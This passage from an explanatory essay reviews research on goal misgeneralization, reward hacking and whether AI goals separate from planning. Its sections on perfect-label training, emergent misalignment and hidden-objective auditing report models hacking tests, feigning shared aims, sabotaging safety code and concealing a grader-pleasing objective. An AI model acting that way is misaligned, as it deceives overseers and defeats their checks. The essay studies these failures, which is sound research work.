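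Another experiment shows that an agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

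More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), in which Shah and colleagues separated this failure from specification gaming, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, it kept using the cheese's usual corner as a clue until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

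CoinRun clearly supports the claim that a correct reward can produce an agent with a different goal, but Turner and the defenders of the inner/outer split agree about that. It provides little support for Turner's claim that inner alignment is very hard. Training with an accurate reward on slightly more varied levels was enough to produce an agent that reliably goes for coins, which satisfies Hubinger's looser definition. The agent doesn't need to care about its score, so this success doesn't count against Turner's objection to grader-optimizers.

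*CoinRun* also describes an experiment in which an agent kept learning on levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward information there. The experiment used an algorithm designed to detect when a concept learned in training could extend to new cases in several ways, and the paper reports that the agent learned to go for the coin.

### The same last lesson after different first lessons

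If a reward only adjusts what a network already does, the result should depend on what the network learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, giving 108 agents. Training with distracting objects in the maze brought the total to 298.

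They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which the agent had never seen, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents mostly had sensible preferences between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using the method that ranks chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time.

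The preferences depended on the agent's whole training history. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds after the second stage, which had never rewarded either. When the two objects shared a feature, the earlier training also interfered with the later training. An agent that learned to seek red diamonds and then red crosses cared more about red, and much less about crosses, than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

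A short calculation shows how this can happen. Brown and Young's model treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object with features $\phi$ changes the agent's feature values from $w_0$ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $v^*$ is the value at which the agent pursues the object reliably enough for learning to stop. Suppose $v^* = 2$ and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so further training only has to supply the missing 1, which it splits equally between red and cross.

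| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agents in the top two rows had the same final training task and both value a red cross at 2, so they do equally well on that task. But if they have to choose between a red diamond and a black cross, the agent trained only on red crosses is indifferent, while the other picks the red diamond 88% of the time. The reward function in the final stage can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both.

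Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour, and crosses mattered most. With 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time when the agent had a clear preference. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.28%, but one that used both objects without their order reached 87.10%. The order therefore explained little of the variation overall, though it mattered when the two objects shared a feature.

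These results fit Turner's view of training better than the idea that an agent adopts its latest objective, and they also fit his expectation that agents will end up with several values. But the mazes were built around separable features, the network had only 4.8 million weights, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They also cite research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of early training.

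### Correct answers and bad reasoning

In CoinRun, the training levels did not settle which goal was right. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on work that Turner mentored, rules out that ambiguity as an explanation by drawing its training and test problems from the same set. Ariana Azarbal and her collaborator used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. Code can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as reward hacking.

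The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to make sure it passed the tests even if that meant writing special cases. It hacked the tests 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers to each problem, used an automated judge to keep only the honest ones, and removed by hand two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each containing the model's reasoning and code.

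The researchers trained copies of the model on these examples in two ways. In standard training, they kept the instruction to pass the tests, and the model hacked less afterwards. In what they call recontextualized training, they removed that instruction, so the same answers appeared to follow from an ordinary request. That model hacked significantly more than the baseline on new problems from the same set, even though every solution in its training data was honest.

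The likely reason is in the reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. The model learned to imitate this text along with the code. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the final code, the loss for one example is

$$L = -\log P(r \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, r)$$

The labels were perfect only for $y$, which may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that a model plans to pass the tests in 10% of its responses and hacks in half of those, for an overall hacking rate of 5%. If training makes such plans more common, raising their share to 32%, the overall rate rises to 8% even as the hacking rate among those responses falls to a quarter. If another model started with such plans in 80% of its responses and also hacked in half of those, training it to the same final rates would lower its overall hacking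 rate from 40% to 8%.

The experiments on other models showed a similar pattern. In every model, recontextualized training on GPT-4o-mini's answers led to more hacking than standard training on the same answers. Compared with before training, hacking increased in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Language models can pass traits to copies of themselves through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which may have strengthened the result in GPT-4o-mini. But that effect doesn't normally carry over to a different model, so it can't be the whole explanation.

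Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trained on the code without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Without it, the reasoning is the most plausible cause but is unproven. She and her collaborator tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

This is fairly good evidence that grading outcomes correctly isn't enough, even in the situations that are graded. But one can describe the problem as incomplete grading, since the loss rewarded the model for copying reasoning that nobody had checked. A proponent of better graders could respond by grading the reasoning too. The researchers were wary of this, because penalizing suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide it.

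### Different instructions with the same reward

Adding an instruction may make a model better, just as removing one can make it worse. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, including Turner, tried this later in 2025 in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They had a model answer prompts that discouraged bad behaviour, then trained it as if those answers had followed prompts that permitted it. The model therefore practises behaving well even when the instructions permit bad behaviour. This made models less likely to learn to flatter users or write special cases for incorrect tests, even though the training signal still favoured such behaviour.

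The policy-gradient equation allows for this, because a language model's prompt is part of the state in which it acts. Rewarding the same answer therefore strengthens different behaviour depending on whether that answer was forbidden, allowed or requested in the prompt.

A closely related method, inoculation prompting, permits the unwanted behaviour during training and withdraws the permission afterwards. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks like those Anthropic used for its real models. The tasks had loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them.

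The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sometimes tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project. Training it to behave well in ordinary conversations fixed its behaviour there, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed a line of the training prompt to say that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time in training, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. They think a model learns from pretraining text to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, so rewarding forbidden cheating also encourages other bad behaviour. Permitting the cheating weakens this association.

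This is strong evidence for the chisel view, because the reward function and the rewarded behaviour were nearly the same but the consequences were very different. It also supports Pope's proposal to look for the right kind of inner alignment failure, because the reward favoured cheating and the developers wanted a model that didn't make cheating part of its character.

But it isn't evidence that good grading is unnecessary. Closing the loopholes also prevented the wider misalignment, and anyone who wants working code would prefer that solution. *Steering RL Training*, which compares methods for preventing reward hacking, uses a baseline model trained without any loophole. A successful method must produce a model that hacks no more than that baseline and does at least as well on the task. A model that still hacks 99% of the time in training fails this standard, however well it behaves elsewhere.

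### A loss that matches human costs too closely

Turner's comparison with a chisel implies that a loss that looks less like the designers' goal can sometimes serve that goal better. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Misaligned by Design*, using programs that classify images. Suppose doctors consider missing a case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A natural choice is to train a program with a loss that counts missed cases 99 times as heavily. Another is to train it with an ordinary loss, which treats all errors alike, and adjust its predictions afterwards to reflect the doctors' priorities.

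The adjustment is simple. If the program estimates the probability of pneumonia as $q$, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is

$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1 - q)}$$

An estimate of 5% becomes a prediction of 84%, 50% becomes 99%, and 90% becomes 99.9%. Because the predictions for a 50% case and a 90% case are nearly the same, learning to distinguish them would barely reduce the program's loss if the weights were already present during training. The weights correctly encourage caution, but over much of the range they also weaken the training signal for learning from the X-ray.

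Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with ordinary training followed by an adjustment, using chest X-rays and photographs of everyday objects, with five training runs for each condition. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only weighted training had used in training. Ordinary training with the adjustment had the lower average loss in every application. Its loss was about 7% lower for pneumonia (0.749 versus 0.805) and 27% lower for a task that gave extra weight to pictures of cats. In nearly every application, its worst run beat the best run with weighted training.

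The benefit was smaller when they scored the final classifications by their value to people. That value rose by about 6% for pneumonia but didn't change for two of the other chest conditions. Either the training or a later adjustment still had to account for how bad each error was for people, and weighted training did significantly better than ordinary training when nobody adjusted the predictions afterwards.

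Autor and colleagues use "inner" for the problem of turning estimated probabilities into predictions that account for the costs, and "outer" for the problem of learning those probabilities from images. A program can therefore handle the costs correctly and still have learned too little about pneumonia. The usual inner alignment problem doesn't arise here, because these programs don't pursue anything in the relevant sense. Autor and colleagues borrow the division as an analogy and say they aren't claiming to have found a mesa-optimizer.

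Their result therefore has no bearing on whether inner alignment is anti-natural. It supports Turner's more modest claim that a loss need not represent what the designers want. The comparison is clean because the designers knew their goal exactly and could have used it as the loss. A defender of careful objectives could fairly object that the designers still needed to know the right costs to make the adjustment. Nobody has a formula for adding the right goals after training to an agent that acts over months.

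### A model trained to please its graders

The strongest evidence against Turner comes from a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained in 2025 to seek high ratings from reward models. Reward models are networks that predict how much people will like an answer, and developers use them to supply rewards. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the study for which the model was made, tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective.

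The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of the errors and to avoid revealing what it was doing. Afterwards it also exploited the errors they had held back, which it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

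This generalization is the important result because learning 47 separate habits would not explain the other five. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing how it was made also discovered this aim.

The model comes closer than the woman with the electrode to what Turner said nobody had ever seen. It also weakens his complaint that nobody knows how to produce inner alignment to a grader, because its training consisted of telling it what the graders like and then rewarding it for acting on some of that information. Developers of ordinary language models do something similar by accident if the pretraining text discusses reward models and the later rewards contain the errors the text describes.

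But the model pursued what fictional documents described reward models as rating highly, which differed from the loss that trained it, so this isn't inner alignment in the strict sense. In that respect the model resembles the agent that wants plans Albert Einstein would rate highly, and it is a better example of a grader-optimizer than of a system that has adopted its base objective. It also still answered questions and wrote usable recipes, though with some unwanted chocolate, so a desire for high ratings could be one of the many values that Turner expected AI systems to have.

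The experiment also doesn't show whether the model would look for errors that nobody had told it about, as Turner's dangerous agent does when it studies its grader. Marks and colleagues showed that their model would use errors it had read about, which requires much less initiative. Even so, the claim that a capable system can't easily acquire a general aim of pleasing its grader now looks wrong. The experiment doesn't refute the claim that training rarely makes this a system's only aim, but it can't show how often the aim arises by accident, because the researchers produced it deliberately.

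### Turner's test of his own view

In December 2022, Turner gave the chisel view about a year to produce experimentally confirmed insights. The CoinRun experiments don't count because Langosco and colleagues published them before his essay. The best candidate from 2023 is a study by Mini and colleagues, including Turner, of a maze-solving agent. Brown and Young cite it for finding circuits that influence what the agent pursues. Whether the study meets Turner's test depends on what those circuits show, which is a question about the network's internals.

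The other relevant results came in 2025 and 2026, well after the deadline. In a comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to the reward. He says this way of thinking had led him to suggest that perfect labels might still cause bad generalization, but he admits that he didn't predict the exact result.

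Some readers thought he was claiming too much credit. One pointed out that people had worried long before 2022 about AI systems that score well in training for the wrong reasons. Another replied that those worries usually concern a system that gets high rewards to serve some other goal, whereas the model in this experiment had picked up a useless habit of thinking about hacks. A third thought that many researchers would have guessed the result once they knew the design, but that coming up with the experiment was the hard part and Turner's view had helped with that.

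One commenter distinguished two claims. The first, which the experiment tested, is that training on a line of written reasoning makes a model more likely to write similar reasoning. The second, Turner's older claim, is about computations inside the network. An update favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that originally produced them. The commenter thought both claims were probably largely true but was more confident in the first. Turner's comment quotes the original wording of his 2022 essay on reward, which he had since conceded isn't true in general.

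His test counted only insights that *depended* on the chisel view, which excludes some of the best evidence for that view. Autor and colleagues reached their result by treating the loss as a set of incentives for the program, which is almost the opposite of Turner's way of talking. Brown and Young took their inspiration from psychological models of conditioning. Their findings make the chisel view more credible, but they don't show that anyone needed that view to reach them.

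The work on perfect labels and recontextualization most plausibly passes, because Turner was involved in both and the ideas follow naturally from asking what each update strengthens. Inoculation prompting is a similar practical success, though one could also arrive at it by noticing that models learn from context. If the maze study doesn't count, Turner should have become more pessimistic at the end of 2023, but he would have had good reason to regain some confidence two years later.

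## Whether goals and problem-solving separate inside AI systems

The two-step plan would be much easier to carry out if a trained network kept its goal in one place and its problem-solving in another. Designers could then replace the goal directly instead of relying on training to instill the right one. Programmers build route-finding software this way, with a map, a method for finding short routes, and a destination that a driver can change without changing anything else. A commuter who has memorized every turn between home and the office has no separate destination to change, so his list of turns won't help him get to the hospital.

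To show that a network's goal is largely separate from its problem-solving, researchers have to find something inside the network that represents the goal, change it, and then see the network pursue the new goal about as well as it pursued the old one. How well it pursues the new goal matters because nearly any damage to a network changes its behaviour. An edit that makes an agent wander about has removed a goal without showing that another could replace it.

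### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) bets that capable networks will keep their goals separate from their problem-solving. His proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", requires very good tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. People would use these tools to find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find its internal search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept.

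The proposal assumes that AI systems will contain a general search process that can work towards many different targets. It also assumes that they will form many of the same concepts as people, so that there is a suitable target for the search.

Wentworth keeps the division into outer and inner alignment but handles the inner part with surgery instead of the usual training. He says the inner problem disappears completely if the surgery works. Someone still has to choose the target, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in the AI's own concepts than "human values". He also expects that people would have to repeat the surgery during training, while the search is only partly formed, because if they waited they could end up with a misaligned AI first. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

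Readers mostly doubted the assumption about search. One pointed out that a network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It may compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with them. Changing the rule for choosing among those plans won't necessarily produce good plans for a new goal.

Wentworth answered that a good search doesn't try everything, and that its shortcuts often work for many goals. A standard algorithm called A* illustrates this. It explores a maze by repeatedly extending the route through the square $n$ with the lowest value of

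$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps needed to reach the square and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps that remain. One way to get the estimate is to ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the destination. That shortcut works for any destination, so nobody has to invent a new one when the destination changes.

The chess program Stockfish is a harder case. It also searches, but a commenter noted that it relies on specialized knowledge of which positions lead to a win, including tables of solved endgames. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to discard the tables and compute new ones. The commenter thought such specialization would help with most tasks, and compared general methods with sorting a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which is far slower than a standard algorithm such as quicksort. For ten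 items, random shuffling takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort takes about 24 comparisons.

Quicksort can sort by price, age or any other rule the user supplies. It is fast because it exploits a property that all orderings share. A shortcut can therefore be specific to an environment, such as using straight-line distance in a maze, without being specific to a goal. Only goal-specific shortcuts make a system harder to retarget.

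Wentworth thought that good enough tools could retarget even an adult human's search, since people already take on almost arbitrary tasks. As an example, he described a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth's critic replied that something in the person decides which task to give the search, and that this part might be what needs aligning. Wentworth said he would fix only the outermost goal and let the search set its own subgoals. The critic accepted this as a possible design but still expected AI systems to rely mainly on knowledge tuned to their training and only a little on search. The critic also asked why training wouldn't already have installed a fixed outermost goal, such as reward, if having one works so well.

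### What flexibility costs

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren Millidge, 2023) gives a general reason to expect goals and problem-solving to be mixed together. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. Millidge distinguishes two readings of the thesis. Orthogonality in design means that people could build an AI for any goal. Orthogonality at run time means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, which he thinks takes a lot of computation.

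He divides a fully flexible agent into three parts. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks those consequences, and a planner uses both to find the best plan. One can replace any part without changing the others. Model-free reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a network to produce good actions directly, so the network's knowledge of how to act depends on the reward. If the reward changes, the old policy may be very bad. The network may also have ignored facts about its environment that didn't matter for the original reward.

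Designers accept this because planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computation. On an open grid of 100 squares, an agent that always has the same destination can store one move for each square, or 100 moves in total. To store the best move for every destination, it needs 10,000. A planner needs only a map of the 180 connections between neighbouring squares, but it may have to examine all 100 squares to find each new route. If the agent will only ever go to one place, storing 100 moves is the best choice because it takes the least memory and the agent doesn't have to search for a route.

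Millidge offers no measurements, and he says the important unknown is how steep this trade-off is for very capable systems. He expects most systems to fall between the extremes, as he thinks people do. Mixing goals with problem-solving isn't necessarily bad for safety. One reader inferred that an AI trained for friendly conversation would be hard to turn towards seeking power, but that an AI trained to play long strategy games would be easy to turn.

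### The maze agent's cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

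In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. That distance ignores walls, so it shouldn't affect a pure route planner. The agent apparently has at least two goals, and seeing cheese nearby helps to activate one of them.

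About halfway through, the network represents the picture of the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Eleven of these channels track the position of the cheese. To test their role, the researchers replaced their values with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different position.

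They then edited one number out of 32,768, as if there were cheese at a position they had picked. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the correct moves along a path and calculated a typical probability per step:

$$\bar{p} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Averaged over all the open squares of small mazes, this per-step probability was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. On a ten-step path, these values would give the agent a 1.3% or 2.6% chance, respectively, of reaching the chosen square without a wrong move. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

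These edits show that part of the network's navigation can be redirected to a new destination. But an edit that puts imaginary cheese somewhere is more like giving the agent a false belief about where the cheese is than giving it a new desire, because an agent that could only want cheese would respond the same way.

Another experiment came closer to changing what the agent pursues. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference while the agent was choosing a move. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, and the two edits also worked when combined. However, adding the cheese difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it seek the corner less. Both should have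 worked if each difference simply controlled how strongly the agent pursued a goal. The researchers also found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese.

The study, which Turner supervised, met the deadline for his test of the chisel view, and it supports his expectation that agents will have several values tied to different contexts. On a strict reading, though, his test failed in 2023. Mini and colleagues examined networks that were already trained and didn't vary the loss, and anyone curious about Langosco and colleagues' maze agent could have done the same work without thinking of loss as a chisel.

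### Plans in a box-pushing game

The maze agent needs little foresight, but an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban needs more. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies have examined agents with a network design called DRC, which repeats its computation a few times before each move. These agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that such a network represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

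In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded these plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For every square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from where. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

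They also changed the agent's plans. In levels designed with a short route and a long route to the same result, they added activity to the network that meant "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90–99% of levels, depending on which layer of the network they edited. In levels where a box could take either route, the agent pushed it the long way in 56–81%. Edits of similar size in random directions did this in at most 34% of levels. The agent's plan therefore causes its behaviour.

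*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how one DRC network constructs its plans. It identifies 59 channels that hold planned moves. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means the agent will go right from there or push a box right. The network's weights extend each planned path by a square or so at a time. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and weaken it until an alternative takes over. When two paths conflict at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

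To confirm this, the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, and the agent solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced its success by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also got an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which improved the planning without changing what the plan was for.

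It is less clear whether anyone could swap the agent's goal. These interventions changed its route or next move, but it was still solving the same puzzle rather than pursuing a new aim, such as pushing boxes into corners. The network extends plans backward from whatever it registers as a target. One could perhaps make it treat another square as a target, much as Mini and colleagues created imaginary cheese, but the agent would still be trying to put boxes on targets.

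Part of the goal also seems to be built into the planning. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so a 20-step route lowered its score by 1 point more than a 10-step route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network nevertheless doesn't give the longer route a lower value. The agent usually takes the shorter route because both routes grow at about the same speed during planning and the shorter one connects to the target first. A designer who wanted the agent to prefer long routes would have to change how the planning works, because the network has no length penalty to reverse.

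Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether agents can be mesa-optimizers, and that its learned values differ from the training reward in a harmless way. Their evidence that the network searches is strong. It weakens the idea that model-free training produces only local habits, and supports Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that varied, difficult tasks lead networks to learn search. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for that is weaker, because the network's preference for short routes exists only in how the search runs. These results support Wentworth's expectation that training can produce search, and Millidge's that the goal won't separate neatly from the search.

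Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another network design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The repeated computation in a DRC network suits planning unusually well, and on a Sokoban board the network has an obvious place to store each planned move.

### An agent that accepts any reward

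The maze and Sokoban agents each learned from one reward, so a replaceable goal would have been of little use. Researchers can instead train an agent from the start to take its objective as an input. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) does this with the forward-backward method. The agent first explores without rewards. Someone then specifies a reward, and a short calculation produces a policy for it.

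For rewards that depend only on the state, the derivation begins with where an agent will go. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The expected number of times it visits state $s'$, with visits $t$ steps away discounted by $\gamma^t$, is

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

This quantity has no reward in it. Once someone chooses a reward $r$, the agent's expected total reward is the number of visits to each state times the reward there:

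$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

Each policy gets a label $z$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. Touati and Ollivier train two networks, $F$ and $B$, which also output lists of $d$ numbers, so that for every label

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often the state occurs in the training data, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Roughly, $F$ represents where the agent is heading and $B$ represents how to get to a state. Substituting this into the formula for expected reward gives

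$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[ r(s)\, B(s) \right]$$

A single list of numbers, $z_r$, represents the whole reward function and can be calculated by averaging over states the agent has already visited.

Touati and Ollivier define $\pi_z$ as the policy that always takes the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. When $z = z_r$, that value is the agent's expected reward under its own policy, so the agent always takes the best action given how it will behave later. By a standard theorem, a policy with this property is optimal. If $F$ and $B$ are exact, the agent therefore has an optimal policy for every reward and doesn't have to plan.

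In a very small example, an agent in a corridor chooses between a left room and a right room and then stays there. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its discounted number of visits to the chosen room is $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$. Suppose the rewards are always in the rooms, and the training data contain the two rooms equally often. Then the following values are exact:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
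| $F$ for going left | 1 | 0 |
| $F$ for going right | 0 | 1 |
| $B$ for the left room | 2 | 0 |
| $B$ for the right room | 0 | 2 |

If the left room is worth 3 and the right room 5, then $z_r = (3, 5)$, and the agent goes right because that scores higher. If the right room's value changes to −5, then $z_r = (3, -5)$ and the agent goes left, while $F$ and $B$ stay the same. The experiments on trained maze and Sokoban networks looked for this kind of separation, where the goal is in a known place and anyone can change it. In larger environments, $F$ also depends on $z$, because the agent's later actions depend on its goal.

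Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pacman*. It reached chosen positions about as well as methods trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also take on tasks that those methods couldn't. To make the agent reach one place and avoid another, they subtracted a multiple of $B$ for the forbidden place from $B$ for the target. To send it to the nearer of two targets, they added the two values of $B$.

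An agent that uses this method stores its answers, as Millidge expects of an efficient system, yet it can switch goals, as Wentworth's proposal requires. So an agent can be retargeted even if it has no search process. But storing answers for a wide range of goals takes a lot of memory. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact solution needs a $d$ at least as large as the number of combinations of state and action. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves per square needs lists of at least 400 numbers, and an environment with continuous positions needs infinitely long ones.

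Shorter lists lose information about the reward. In the two-room example, suppose $d = 1$ and $B = 1$ for both rooms. A reward of 3 on the left and −3 on the right then gives

$$z_r = \tfrac{1}{2}(3)(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3)(1) = 0$$

The agent now has no reason to prefer either room, although the designer's reward favours the left. In real mazes, the loss usually shows up as blurring. With $d = 25$, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. Around 100 numbers were enough to navigate in *Ms. Pacman*, where rewards depended only on position. Zheng and colleagues show that shorter lists always leave some rewards for which the predictions can be arbitrarily bad.

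Training is also difficult because $F$ depends on the policies and the policies are defined by $F$, so they are not guaranteed to converge. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circularity by learning $F$ and $B$ for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. The agent can then improve on that policy by one step for any reward, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. In practice, this simpler version did better, with an average improvement of 24% across ten control tasks.

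*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) extends this line of work to a humanoid body. "Zero-shot" means the system gets no extra training for each new task. The tasks include holding poses such as a push-up, a bridge and a handstand. Results varied widely between poses, and every method in the comparison did worse on the handstand than on the average pose. A body with many joints can move in far more ways than a point in a maze, so it is a much better test of whether one set of stored answers can serve many goals.

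All these methods also depend on what the agent has explored. If the training data never include a locked room, the agent won't know what is inside it or how to open the door, whatever the choice of $z$.

### Tasks from a prompt

Language models are a more familiar example of systems that take their objective as an input. With the same weights, a model will translate a letter, look for a mistake in a proof or argue for a higher salary, depending on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues compare a reward given to a pretrained agent to a prompt that tells it how to behave.

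A prompt is much less precise than $z_r$. In the forward-backward method, a formula connects the reward to the behaviour, and the errors come from limits that researchers can study. No such formula links a request like "make this report better" to the behaviour a language model should produce. One of Millidge's readers suggested that language models have a limited form of orthogonality, in which they can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data. That covers most goals a person might have, but there is less reason to expect the models to pursue stranger goals well. The reader thought this was most true of models that haven't been trained further with reinforcement learning to achieve results, though some of the flexibility probably survives that training.

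The prompt also doesn't determine everything a model pursues. When Marks and colleagues' model wrote a recipe that the prompt asked for, its tendency to favor chocolate came from training. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model likewise misbehaved on tasks whose prompts hadn't asked it to. A model can therefore take on very different tasks and still have lasting tendencies that affect how it does them.

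### A task is not a final goal

These systems pursue an objective that people specify, but it isn't the objective used to train them, so their success doesn't prove that inner alignment is easy. This is an inference from how the methods work. Neither Touati and Ollivier nor Zheng and colleagues make this claim.

In the forward-backward method, training reduces the error in predicting visits, which one can write as

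$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s') - \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}\right)^2\right]$$

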